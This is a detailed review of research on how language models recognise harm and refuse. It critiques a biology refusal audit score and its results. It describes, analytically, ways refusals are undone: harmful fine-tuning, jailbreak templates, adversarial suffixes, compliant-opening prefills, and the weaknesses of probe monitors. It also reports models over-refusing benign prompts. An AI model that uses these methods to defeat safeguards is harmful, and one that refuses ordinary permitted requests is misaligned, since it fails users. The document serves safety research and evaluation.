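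Fine-tuning can also change behaviour without changing recognition. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples in which the response complied with a harmful instruction. The models began to accept other harmful instructions, but their harm scores for those instructions hardly changed, however many examples the researchers used. Adding the refusal direction still made the fine-tuned models refuse, though a little less reliably after more training. The training seems to have weakened the link between recognising harm and refusing while leaving both abilities in place. A developer therefore can't infer from intact harm recognition that a modified model is still safe.

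Studies of other models also suggest that recognising harm and refusing are separate. *SafeDepth* (2026) examines models that can skip some of their layers. A probe at layer 16 strongly identified prompts as harmful, but whether the model refused could depend on whether it ran or skipped one later layer. The same change did not affect another 170 refusals, so this layer mattered for only some prompts.

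In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), researchers strengthened a direction associated with harm recognition. In Qwen2.5 and Mistral, over 93% of the resulting changes in the model's interpretation led to a refusal. But while instructions led to refusals, story prompts led to darker stories. The researchers interpret these stories as the model recognising harm without refusing. A direction that represented grim subject matter rather than harm could have had the same effect, as happened with the scam-email feature that Anthropic amplified.

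### Refusals that depend on the first few words

The link between recognising harm and refusing also seems to depend on how a response begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

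Starting a response with a refusal phrase strongly affects the rest of it, even in models without safety training. Qi and colleagues also tested the pretrained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which had no such training and gave harmful responses to 68.6% and 85.4% of the instructions, respectively. When the researchers supplied a refusal phrase as the first words of the response, the rates fell to 2.1–16.4% for Llama 2 and 1.0–14.1% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. A model can learn from ordinary documents that text beginning with a refusal usually continues as one.

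Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by changing only the opening words of a response, and Qi and colleagues found signs that it does. They compared each chat model's predictions with those of its pretrained version at each token of harmful responses, and found that they differed most in the first few tokens. If a response had already begun to comply, the chat models often continued it, and the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to more than half as the compliant opening got longer.

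Training probably explains this. The example conversations people write for training rarely show a model starting to help and then refusing. When the model is later trained on its own scored responses, it nearly always refuses harmful requests at the start, so it produces few partly harmful responses that scoring could correct.

A refusal that depends on its first few words could still rest on harm recognition, because the model might represent the request as harmful but use that information only when choosing how to begin. Later research supports this possibility. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that opens the model's turn partway through responses and read the activations at that marker. The further a harmful response had gone, the more clearly those activations distinguished it from a harmless one. The activations at the model's own most recent word distinguished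 the two much less clearly.

This result may be compatible with that of Zhao and colleagues, who found mainly refusal at the closing markers. A model that reaches a new marker after harmful text may be about to refuse, so the activations there could reflect an approaching refusal as well as harm. Either way, the model carried information that it wasn't using while it continued to help.

Training can make refusals less shallow. Qi and colleagues did this by training on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents another training method and measures how strongly it discourages unsafe text at each point in a response. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the effect was 2.7 times as large as with a standard method, averaged over three models. The 2024 conclusions about shallow refusals therefore need checking again for each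 new model.

### Using harm recognition to catch what refusals miss

If a model represents a request as harmful but answers it, a developer could read the harm signal directly and block the request. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, which labels an instruction harmful if its harm score is positive. The basic version needed only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They tested it on prompts that each chat model had handled wrongly and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. Each cell below gives Latent Guard's accuracy, then Llama Guard 3's, in per cent.

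| Prompts the chat model handled wrongly | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a string of text added to defeat refusal | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100.0 / 97.8 |
| Harmful, reworded persuasively | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Harmful, inside a jailbreak template | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmful, unaltered but answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
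| Harmless but refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and worse in three. Its advantage was largest on persuasively reworded prompts, though with Llama 2 it still missed more than half of them. It also correctly identified most of the harmless prompts that the models had refused, which is further evidence that the models had represented those prompts as harmless.

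On other collections of text the result was often reversed. On OpenAI's published test set, which has eight categories of unsafe content, Llama Guard 3 detected between 50% and 94% of the examples, depending on the category, while the Qwen2 version of Latent Guard detected between 20% and 51%. On a set of real user conversations, the Llama 2 version of Latent Guard detected more unsafe prompts than Llama Guard 3 (72.7% against 47.2%), but it labelled only 35.3% of the safe prompts correctly. Adding a few examples from OpenAI's set to the Qwen2 version raised its detection rate to at least 83% in every category. The activations evidently contained the relevant information, but the averages from the original examples didn't capture it.

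Other harm detectors that read activations have the same weakness. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for harmful prompts were more than 98% accurate on new examples from their training datasets. On other datasets, accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, and some probes got nearly everything wrong. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. A high score on familiar data is weak evidence that a probe detects the model's recognition of harm.

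Small changes in a prompt can also affect a probe's score. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typos shift activations without changing how the model interprets the user's intent. The shift is large at the misspelled token and fades quickly over the following ones. A low probe score on a misspelled request may therefore reflect the misspelling more than the content of the request.

Google DeepMind nonetheless uses probes in versions of Gemini available to users. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which informed those probes, tested probe designs on requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs performed poorly when moved from short prompts to long ones, so the team designed new ones that handled long prompts better. The team got the best accuracy with little computation by combining probes with a language model prompted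 to classify requests.

Probes for a different purpose have generalised well. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) studies probes that detect when an agent has read a document containing an attacker's hidden instructions. Probes trained in English also worked in Chinese, and vice versa, and larger training sets improved results on unfamiliar material. With Qwen3 8B, the probes' AUROC stayed at 0.999 or higher under two kinds of deliberate attack. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But hidden instructions are a fairly specific target, while "harmful" covers everything from harassment to weapons, so a harm probe may well need far more varied training data.

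A probe of this kind also makes it harder to distinguish a filter from the model. If a company's probe detects the model's own recognition of harm and blocks the request, the refusal depends on that recognition, but the probe produces the refusal, not the model. Like any other filter's refusal, it is not internally backed.

### From general harms to biology

Zhao and colleagues tested three old open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They caution that larger models may work differently. They call their study a proof that a separate harm signal exists, but do not claim to have described it fully. Their prompts covered general harms such as fraud, hacking and violence.

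Their own results give a reason not to assume that the same harmfulness direction works for biology. They computed refusal and harmfulness directions in Qwen2 for each of several categories of harm. The refusal direction for hateful and violent content had an average similarity of 0.89 with those of the other categories, but the harmfulness direction averaged only 0.6. They also asked Qwen2 whether hateful or violent prompts could cause harm. Subtracting the harmfulness direction for that category made it answer "No" every time, while subtracting the one for political campaigning did so only 32% of the time, and subtracting an average over all the categories did so 52% of the time. The direction for adult content also worked every time, so some categories do share a direction, but we can't tell in advance whether dangerous biology shares one with fraud or violence.

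*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from biology. The study used WMDP, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that tests for hazardous knowledge, including 1,273 questions on biosecurity. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B received each question both as multiple choice and as an open question, without the answer choices. Llama almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions it refused in most of its attempts at the open version, and it answered those questions correctly about as often as the other questions. Whether a model knew the answer did not predict whether it would refuse.

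The refusal signal also changed with the format. For questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the cosine similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was 0.11–0.12. When the same questions came with answer choices and an instruction to reply with one letter, the similarity fell to about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The instruction mattered more than the choices, and adding it cut the probability that Llama would begin with its usual refusal word from about 0.5 to 0.05. In Qwen the difference in similarity was small and was based on few refused questions, so the researchers treat it as only suggestive.

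The hazard in a question is the same in both formats, so an auditor who used the refusal direction to measure hazard would be badly misled. Epifantsev and colleagues took their refusal direction from general harmful prompts and didn't measure a harmfulness direction, so we don't know whether Llama represented the multiple-choice questions as hazardous while it picked a letter. To find out, someone would have to derive a harm signal from hazardous biology prompts, check it against harmless prompts on the same topics, and read it before the model reaches the instruction about format.

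## A score for whether a refusal matches internal features

DeLeeuw's divergence score, D, compares a label for what a model wrote with the features active while the model wrote it. DeLeeuw calls a refusal with a low D "deep" because the model's internal state fits its words. A refusal with a high D is "shallow", and reframing the request may be enough to undo it.

### From a response to five numbers

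The model first writes a response to the prompt. DeLeeuw samples the response with some randomness, so a second run on the same prompt could produce a different response and score. As the model writes, software records the activations at one layer about halfway through it. This is layer 12 in Gemma 2 2B-IT and layer 17 of 35 text layers in Gemma 4 E2B-IT, a newer small Google model. The count of 35 comes from Shaw (2026), *gemma-loupe*, a set of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 4 E2B-IT.

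A sparse autoencoder then turns each token's activations into features. For Gemma 2, DeLeeuw used an autoencoder from the public Gemma Scope collection. It has about 16,000 features, of which about 82 are active on an average token. Google had not released an autoencoder for Gemma 4, so DeLeeuw trained one with 6,144 features.

The software averages each feature's activity over the tokens of the response, leaving out the prompt. A catalogue assigns selected features to five categories, which reduces thousands of averages to five scores. Dividing the scores by their sum gives f:

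f = (biology content, hazard vocabulary, refusal, hedging, deception correlates)

Deception correlates are features whose activity is associated with deception. DeLeeuw included them because Hubinger and colleagues (2024) had shown that deceptive behaviour can survive safety training.

Averaging can hide a short burst of activity. If the refusal features have an activity of 4 during the first 15 tokens of a response and 0 during the next 135, their average is only 0.4. A firm refusal followed by a long list of safe alternatives may therefore show only weak refusal activity on average.

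The division also removes information, because it turns amounts into shares. Raw scores of 3, 2, 4, 0.5 and 0.5 give f = (0.30, 0.20, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05), and scores ten times as large give the same f. If the refusal score alone rises from 4 to 8, the hazard share falls from 0.20 to 0.14, although the hazard features are as active as before. A low hazard share therefore doesn't establish that the model suppressed anything.

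### From a response to a label

Three judges label the response: a program that searches for typical phrases, Google's Gemini, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku. A weighted vote combines their labels into s, a list of five numbers, one each for "refuse", "comply", "partial", "hedge" and "evade". If the vote goes mostly to "refuse" and partly to "hedge", s might be 0.8 for "refuse" and 0.2 for "hedge".

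The entries of s and f refer to different things, so comparing them directly would be meaningless. DeLeeuw uses a five-by-five table of numbers, the matrix T, to translate the label into the internal activity that one would expect to go with it. The score is

D = 1 − cos(f, Tᵀs)

Here Tᵀs is the expected activity, and the cosine is 1 when the actual activity has the same proportions. The pipeline also sets warning flags, for example when hazard features are active during a refusal.

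DeLeeuw gives the range of D as 0 to 2. But feature activity is normally zero or positive, so the cosine can fall below 0, and D can exceed 1, only if T contains negative numbers.

### A worked example

Take f = (0.30, 0.20, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05), and assume that a refusal predicts activity only in the refusal category and compliance only in the biology category. The length of f is

√(0.30² + 0.20² + 0.40² + 0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.543

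With these assumptions, the cosine is the share in the expected category divided by this length:

D for a refusal = 1 − 0.40/0.543 ≈ 0.26

D for compliance = 1 − 0.30/0.543 ≈ 0.45

The model's internals are the same in both calculations. Only the label differs, so the label is an input to D, and a judge's mistake changes the score as surely as a change inside the model would. Some other cases show how D behaves under the same assumptions:

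| Biology, hazard, refusal, hedging, deception | Label | D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 | Refuse | 0.26 |
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 | Comply | 0.45 |
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 | Half refuse, half comply | 0.09 |
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 | Refuse | 0.63 |
| 0.50, 0.00, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 | Refuse | 0.38 |

In the fourth row the hazard and refusal shares are swapped, and D rises to 0.63, as DeLeeuw intends. In the last row all the hazard activity has moved to the biology category, which ought to make the refusal look better, but D rises from 0.26 to 0.38. With this T, any activity outside the refusal category counts against a refusal, especially when it is concentrated in one category, so D doesn't distinguish activity about harmless biology from activity about a weapon.

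Undecided judges also make a model look more consistent. If they split evenly between refusal and compliance, D falls to 0.09, which is lower than for either label alone. If they give equal weight to all five labels, and each label predicts a different category, D is about 0.18.

Something like this happened in the main Gemma 2 experiment, where a fault in the judging code made it fall back on equal weights and wrongly record 29 of the 75 responses as refusals. DeLeeuw corrected the labels by running a phrase search on the stored responses but reports that the D values are "unchanged". Correcting s should normally change D, so the published values probably still depend on the faulty labels.

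### Where the expected activity comes from

DeLeeuw obtains T in two ways. The main Gemma 2 experiment fits it to data, using pairs of s and f that DeLeeuw calls "known-good". The method is ridge regression, which in its standard form chooses the T that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ‖f − Tᵀs‖² + λ‖T‖²

The first term sums the squared errors in predicting f from s over all responses. The second term penalizes large entries in T, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

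Suppose every response has one definite label. The best prediction for "refuse" then has the same proportions as the average f of all the responses with that label, because the penalty changes the prediction's length and the cosine ignores length. So the score becomes

D = 1 − cos(f, average f of responses with the same label)

With a T fitted to refusals, D measures how unusual a refusal is among refusals. If every refusal in the data had the shares in the fourth row of the table, with twice as much hazard activity as refusal activity, the fitted T would predict exactly those shares, and D would drop from 0.63 to 0. A fitted T will therefore make all of a model's refusals look deep if they are all shallow in the same way.

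Fitting T would make more sense if someone had first shown by other means that the refusals in the data were sound. But the main experiment fitted T to the same 75 responses it then scored. The judges' labels in that experiment can be mixtures, so the simplified formula is only approximate, but the problem remains. When DeLeeuw fitted T to prompts with different framing, the order of the risk tiers reversed.

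The other method assumes T in advance, matching each label mainly with one category, much as in the worked example. DeLeeuw calls the result T_prior. This avoids scoring responses against their own average, but the score then depends on whether the assumed matches are right. Matching "refuse" with refusal features is fairly natural, but it is much less obvious which category "partial" should predict. DeLeeuw describes T_prior as an assumption in one place and as fitted to a combined set of prompts in another. He also warns that D values are comparable only when they come from the same calibration.

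### Should hazard activity count against a refusal?

The two main premises of DeLeeuw's argument for D are that a sound refusal has active refusal features and suppressed hazard features, and that the five categories capture these states. If both are true, and the label and T are right, a high D on a refusal means that the model's words don't match its internal states.

The premise about sound refusals is somewhat intuitive. If a model's internal features still represent how to produce a toxin while it refuses, a small change in the request might make it write out the method. A model whose features no longer represent the topic seems safer.

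But a model has to represent a hazard to refuse because of it. In system C, harm recognition causes the refusal, so an auditor who found no trace of it would have reason to doubt that the refusal was internally backed. System B, which reacts to an alarming word, could have active refusal features and no representation of harm, and it would then get an almost perfect D. If C's harm recognition stays active while C writes, and the catalogue lists it under hazard, D will rank C below B.

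Research on other models supports this objection. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes an experiment on OLMo, an open model, in which researchers swapped parts of the activations between prompts. The model's moral judgements kept changing as they swapped more of its representation of moral content, but the effect on refusal levelled off once they included a single dimension that represents harm. Refusal in that model seems to depend on the harm signal, so it makes little sense to treat the signal's presence as a fault.

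Whether hazard activity is a good or a bad sign depends on what the features represent. They could reflect the topic, harm recognition, or retrieval of the answer, and each would behave differently on test prompts:

| What the feature reflects | Active on a harmless question about the same pathogen? | Active on a hazardous question the model can't answer? | Meaning of activity during a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
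| Topic | Yes | Yes | The response or request concerns that subject |
| Harm recognition | No | Yes | The refusal may be internally backed |
| Retrieval of the answer | No | No | The model may hold the information it is withholding |

Only retrieval fits DeLeeuw's idea of a shallow refusal. Some evidence suggests that models encode answers they refuse to give. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied questions that models often refuse, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They first used jailbreaks to get answers. Then they gave the models the neutral prompt "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation, and trained probes to predict the earlier answers from the resulting activations.

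For the IQ question, the predictions correlated with the models' answers at above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. In Gemma 2 2B-IT, the model that DeLeeuw audited, many probes for occupations reached about 0.6. Probes trained on the pretrained versions sometimes also worked on the fine-tuned versions, which suggests that safety training left much of the information in place.

But Shrivastava and Holtzman used the models' own answers as the standard, and many of the questions have no reliable true answer. The study also didn't cover biology. The neutral sentence didn't ask for the withheld information, so a probe can find an answer that the model isn't about to use. For DeLeeuw's purposes, someone would need to show that hazard features track the specific answer to a dangerous question and that their activity makes the refusal easier to undo.

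### What the five categories capture

The features in DeLeeuw's catalogue can't yet settle which of the three they reflect. The catalogue selects features with Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are:

d = (average activity on high-tier prompts − average activity on low-tier prompts) / typical spread within the groups

A large d means that a feature is much more active on prompts from the more hazardous tiers. The feature could represent harm, but it could also represent topic or vocabulary, which differ between tiers too. If the model refuses one tier more often than the other, refusal features will also have a large d. The size of d is therefore not a clear reason to label one feature "refusal" and another "hazard".

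DeLeeuw looked up some of the features on Neuronpedia, a public website that shows which texts activate a feature, and found that many of the top ones respond to general technical or governance vocabulary. The project's dashboard, *BioRefusalAudit Interactive Explorer* (2026), goes further and describes the circuit behind Gemma 2's refusals as "a biology detector, not a hazard detector". A category's name is therefore a poor guide to what its features represent.

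The choice of layer may also distort D. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in which harm became readable in the middle layers. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction and about six times as large at layer 18, the last layer, as at layer 11. Some of that increase may be unrelated to refusal, since activations often grow from layer to layer anyway. But if Gemma works similarly, a recording at half depth would pick up harm recognition well and refusal poorly, so D would tend to be high for exactly the refusals that follow from harm recognition.

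### The reply from timing

The best reply to the objection is that D averages over only the response tokens, not the prompt. A model could recognise the hazard as it processes the request, decide to refuse, and then write the refusal without representing the hazard any further. On this view, hazard activity means something different during the response than during the prompt, and it is reasonable to count only the response activity against a refusal.

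This fits the findings of Zhao and colleagues, who measured harm and refusal at two positions, both before the first word of the response. If the model recognises harm and starts to form a refusal at those positions, D leaves out the stage that would show whether one caused the other. A low hazard share in the response fits both system C, which recognised the hazard earlier, and system B, which never recognised it.

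A model may also keep representing something after it has decided not to talk about it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studies models trained to keep a secret. When one model gave hints about its secret word without using it, features related to the word were active during the response. Unlike refusing, though, giving hints requires the model to use the secret. A model that concealed the user's gender is a closer parallel to refusing. Its signals were much weaker, but the researchers could still find the secret among the top-ranked features.

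Withheld information can also affect what a model writes. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write a story without revealing it. A second model, shown two stories written with different secrets, could often tell which story went with a given word. The effect disappeared in short texts such as jokes. Most refusals are also short, and the study examined the models' writing rather than their activations, so it gives only limited support to the idea that a hazard stays active in a model while it declines.

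A simpler problem is that refusals often name what they refuse. When a model writes "I can't help with producing this toxin", features for hazard vocabulary will probably be active as it processes those words. "I can't help with that" contains no such vocabulary. D may therefore rate a brief refusal as deeper than one that gives the reason, even if the same recognition of harm caused both.

The same thing happens with refusal features. Each new word depends on the words before it, so once a model has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", features associated with refusing may be active simply because the text is a refusal. The judges label that text and f partly reflects it, so we should expect some agreement between the labels and f whatever caused the model to refuse.

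Auditors could test the reply by measuring harm recognition separately during the prompt and the response. If the reply is right, harm recognition should rise during a hazardous prompt and fall once the model starts to refuse. Refusals with a larger fall should also be harder to undo by rewording the request. Auditors would need to compare refusals with similar wording, so that differences in vocabulary don't produce the result.

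### Monitoring without reading the content

DeLeeuw also proposes D as a way to monitor conversations privately. According to the paper, Jonas Sandbrink used a keynote at the hackathon to call for biosecurity monitoring that doesn't require anyone to read what users write. DeLeeuw suggests that a hospital could audit every response of a clinical assistant without reading the patient's or doctor's prompt, because D comes from "internal feature vectors, not transcripts".

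That description applies to f but not to s. The judges have to read the response to label it, and a response often repeats or reveals the request. If a patient's question mentions a diagnosis, the answer probably will too. Two of the judges are models from outside companies, so a hospital using the standard pipeline would normally send its responses to Google and Anthropic.

A hospital could keep the text on its own machines by using only the phrase search or a judge that runs locally. Software would still scan every response, as any text filter does, and a phrase search would mislabel some of the hedged ones. Dropping the label s would remove the need for a judge, but D can't be computed without it. On its own, f might show that a conversation concerned hazardous biology, but not whether the response matched the model's internal state.

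Activations can also reveal a prompt's text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard conditions, two different prompts almost never produce the same activations at the last token. They also built a method that recovers the exact text one token at a time, trying possible tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded activations. The method needs a copy of the model and one layer's activations at every position.

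Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reach a similar conclusion for GPT-2, a small older model, and consider its last-layer activations as sensitive as the original text. According to *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), any system that stores or transmits activations is in effect handling a "functionally lossless copy" of what the user wrote. An audit that kept full activation records would therefore need to protect them as carefully as transcripts.

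The five numbers in f, by contrast, are averages over a whole response. Many texts could produce the same values, so nobody could reconstruct the wording from them. A hospital that computed f on its own machines, discarded the activations and passed on only the five numbers would disclose very little. But it could do the same with an ordinary text classifier that runs locally and reports only a score. The privacy would come from where the software runs and what data it keeps, not from looking inside the model.

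## What the biology refusal audit found

DeLeeuw gave the same 75 prompts to five small models and labelled each response. He calculated D for two of them, Gemma 2 2B-IT and Gemma 4 E2B-IT. He has only the labels for the other three, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The audit's findings about internal features therefore apply only to the Gemma models.

Of the prompts, 23 are benign, 30 dual-use and 22 hazard-adjacent. They come in four framings: a direct question, an educational request, a role-play, and an indirect, obfuscated version. DeLeeuw wrote each prompt to be something a person could say in a university biology lecture. One hazard-adjacent prompt is a question about how the characteristics of airborne pathogens affect public-health planning, and another is a request for a scene from a pandemic thriller. It isn't obvious that a model should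 refuse either, so a high refusal rate on the hazard-adjacent prompts is not clearly a success.

### Gemma 2 and the wording of the prompts

In the first experiment, Gemma 2 refused nothing. It hedged on all 22 hazard-adjacent prompts and complied with most of the others. DeLeeuw considers this a distinct kind of failure, because an evaluator who counts everything except compliance as a refusal would mistake Gemma 2 for a cautious model.

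The prompts probably explain much of the hedging. They were category descriptions, although the paper's appendix paraphrases them as ordinary requests. A prompt might consist of the tier's name, a topic and the words "dual-use framing". Such a prompt contains no specific request, so a vague reply is reasonable.

DeLeeuw then tested Gemma 2 on 300 explicit requests, 100 per tier, which he generated with a version of Qwen3 4B altered to stop it refusing. The table compares the two sets of prompts. All its D values use T_prior, the calibration that assumes in advance which internal activity goes with each label.

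| Tier and prompt type | Complied | Hedged | Refused | Mean D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, category description | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.478 |
| Benign, explicit | 84% | 0% | 16% | 0.473 |
| Dual-use, category description | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.655 |
| Dual-use, explicit | 76% | 0% | 24% | 0.675 |
| Hazard-adjacent, category description | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.760 |
| Hazard-adjacent, explicit | 33% | 0% | 67% | 0.714 |

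With explicit prompts, the hedging disappeared in every tier, and Gemma 2 refused two-thirds of the hazard-adjacent requests. DeLeeuw concludes that the hedging was "partly a format artifact", which seems too cautious given that none of it remained. The paper's abstract and conclusion still report that Gemma 2 never genuinely refused. That is true of the 75 original prompts but misleading as a description of the model.

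The two sets differ in content as well as format, so the comparison can't show how Gemma 2 would have handled the same requests in different words. The labelling may also have differed, since the corrected labels for the original responses came from a phrase search alone, whereas the follow-up presumably used all three judges.

### Refusal rates in the other models

The three models without D scores never hedged. The last column of the next table gives Youden's J, the difference between the two refusal rates. DeLeeuw doesn't calculate J, but it follows from his rates if the hazard-adjacent prompts count as hazardous.

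| Model | Benign refused | Hazard-adjacent refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30% | 91% | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B-IT, explicit prompts | 16% | 67% | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 83% | 95% | 0.12 |
| Phi-3-mini | 87% | 95% | 0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B-IT, original prompts | 0% | 0% | 0.00 |

Llama separates the tiers best, while Qwen and Phi-3 refuse nearly everything. DeLeeuw notes that Qwen and Phi-3 behave similarly although one is 2.5 times the size of the other, and suggests that training matters more to refusal than model family does. The two models refused 19 and 20 of the 23 benign prompts, and a difference of one prompt is too little to say anything about the effects of training. Llama refused seven of the benign prompts (30%), and its true rate on prompts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 51%.

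The larger problem is that DeLeeuw retested only Gemma 2 with explicit requests. Its refusal rate on hazard-adjacent prompts changed by 67 points when he replaced the category descriptions with those requests. Llama, Qwen and Phi-3 received only the descriptions, so they might also behave quite differently if given explicit requests. A model could even refuse a description because it is labelled hazard-adjacent.

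### The chat template and the 80-token limit

Gemma 4 refused 65 of the 75 prompts when they came with the special markers that open and close each turn in a conversation, and none without them. DeLeeuw doesn't break the 65 refusals down by tier, but only 52 of the prompts are dual-use or hazard-adjacent, so at least 13 of the refused prompts must have been benign. That is more than half of the benign tier, so Gemma 4's J can't be higher than 0.43.

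The markers had a much larger effect here than Zhao and colleagues found in three older models, which kept most of their refusals of harmful instructions without the closing markers. A chat model given bare text may continue it as a document, especially if the text is a category description. If Gemma 4 did this, it didn't refuse because it wasn't treating the text as a request. The result is a useful warning for developers who prompt the model without its template, but it is weak evidence about whether the model recognised a hazard.

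DeLeeuw also reports that both Gemma models refused none of the prompts when he limited responses to 80 tokens. He infers that a model needs room to express a refusal, and warns that companies often limit responses to 80–150 tokens to save time or money. But the limit made no difference for Gemma 2, which also refused none of the prompts at 200 tokens, according to the project's dashboard, *BioRefusalAudit Interactive Explorer*. Gemma 2 can also fit a refusal within 80 tokens, as it did for one of four prompts about growing psilocybin mushrooms.

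An 80-token limit is unlikely to have eliminated the refusals anyway. The model writes one token at a time and normally has no information about where the software will cut it off, so its first 80 tokens should be much the same with or without a limit. For the limit to take Gemma 4 from 65 refusals to none, all 65 would have had to begin after the 80th token, but refusals usually come in the first few words, as Qi and colleagues found with Llama 2 and an earlier Gemma model. Some other difference between the runs is a more likely cause, perhaps the missing markers, since DeLeeuw doesn't say whether the 80-token run included them.

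Gemma 2's label changed between the 80-token and 200-token limits for 14 of the 75 prompts, but only between hedging and compliance. Random sampling would probably also have changed a few labels between two runs at the same limit.

### Psilocybin

DeLeeuw next asked whether models refuse because a subject is biologically dangerous or because it is illegal. He tested this with psilocybin, the active drug in some hallucinogenic mushrooms. US federal law puts it in Schedule I, the most restricted class of drugs, but DeLeeuw describes it as biologically non-toxic, and the US Food and Drug Administration has designated a psilocybin treatment for depression a "Breakthrough Therapy". A model that refuses only biological hazards should therefore discuss it.

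He used 15 prompts on four aspects of the drug. The *BioRefusalAudit Interactive Explorer* gives the full refusal rates, and the last row repeats each model's rate on the 22 original hazard-adjacent prompts.

| Subject of the prompts | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2, 80 tokens | Gemma 2, 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psilocybin: cultivation | 0% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Psilocybin: pharmacology | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
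| Psilocybin: law | 33% | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Psilocybin: clinical use | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hazard-adjacent biology | 91% | 95% | 0% | 0% |

DeLeeuw takes Gemma 2's refusal of 25–50% of the cultivation prompts and none of the hazard-adjacent ones as evidence that refusal in some models follows legality and cultural taboo more than hazard. But the 0% comes from the category descriptions. Gemma 2 refused 67% of the explicit hazard-adjacent requests, which is more than its highest rate for growing psilocybin mushrooms.

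The psilocybin percentages also come from three or four prompts each, so 25% is one refusal and 50% is two. DeLeeuw calls them pilot findings. He says a further run with 27 prompts on cannabis and psilocybin "confirmed directional findings", but gives no rates from it.

The comparison between drugs is just as fragile. In the paper, Gemma 2 refuses 33% of psilocybin cultivation prompts and 0% of cannabis ones, although both drugs are in Schedule I. DeLeeuw suggests the difference arises because cannabis is more familiar and is legal in many US states. On the dashboard, the refusal rate for cannabis is 12.5%, the average of one run with no refusals and another with 25%. If Gemma 2 had a 12.5% chance of refusing a cultivation prompt about either drug, it would still refuse at least one of three psilocybin prompts about a third of the time (1 − 0.875³ ≈ 0.33).

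The paper omits clinical use and law from its own table, and says that Llama "freely discusses psilocybin". In the full table, Llama refuses half of the clinical prompts and a third of the legal ones, but answers every question about growing the mushrooms. Neither legality nor hazard would predict that pattern, and it may be chance, since there are so few prompts.

DeLeeuw found these differences by surface evaluation, although he writes that surface evaluation could not reveal them. The psilocybin runs recorded no internal features, and according to the dashboard, the internal comparison was not completed. A refusal to help someone grow an illegal drug also would not show that a model fails to recognise biological hazards. A developer might want a model to refuse both drug requests and biological-hazard requests, and the model could have a separate reason for each refusal.

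### What the warning flags count

DeLeeuw's pipeline flags refusals in which hazard features are active and, separately, compliant responses in which refusal features are active. He reports both as counts per 100 explicit prompts to Gemma 2. The first count rises from 5 in the benign tier to 19 in the dual-use tier and 39 in the hazard-adjacent tier. Gemma 2 also refused more often in the higher tiers, so there were more refusals to flag, and the rise may not reflect a response to hazard.

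Each count is more informative as a share of the responses that could have raised the flag. DeLeeuw calculates the hazard-adjacent share for the first flag and the dual-use share for the second. The other shares here are calculated the same way.

| Tier | Refusals with active hazard features | Compliant responses with active refusal features |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 5 of 16 (31%) | 82 of 84 (98%) |
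| Dual-use | 19 of 24 (79%) | 76 of 76 (100%) |
| Hazard-adjacent | 39 of 67 (58%) | 33 of 33 (100%) |

The division assumes that each flag appears only on responses with the matching label, which DeLeeuw says he would need to confirm from the run outputs. If so, hazard features were active in a larger share of dual-use refusals than of hazard-adjacent ones. The 21-point difference is about two standard errors, so it could be chance, but there is no sign of a steady rise with hazard. The features seem to be more active when Gemma 2 refuses sensitive biology than ordinary biology, but they could be responding to the topic or vocabulary.

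The second flag is a more serious problem for the audit. Refusal features were active in 191 of 193 compliant responses, so their activity doesn't show that the model is refusing. It also can't show that a refusal is deep, since the features would probably have been active if the model had complied. Either the features in this category have little to do with refusal, or the pipeline's threshold for counting them as active is too low.

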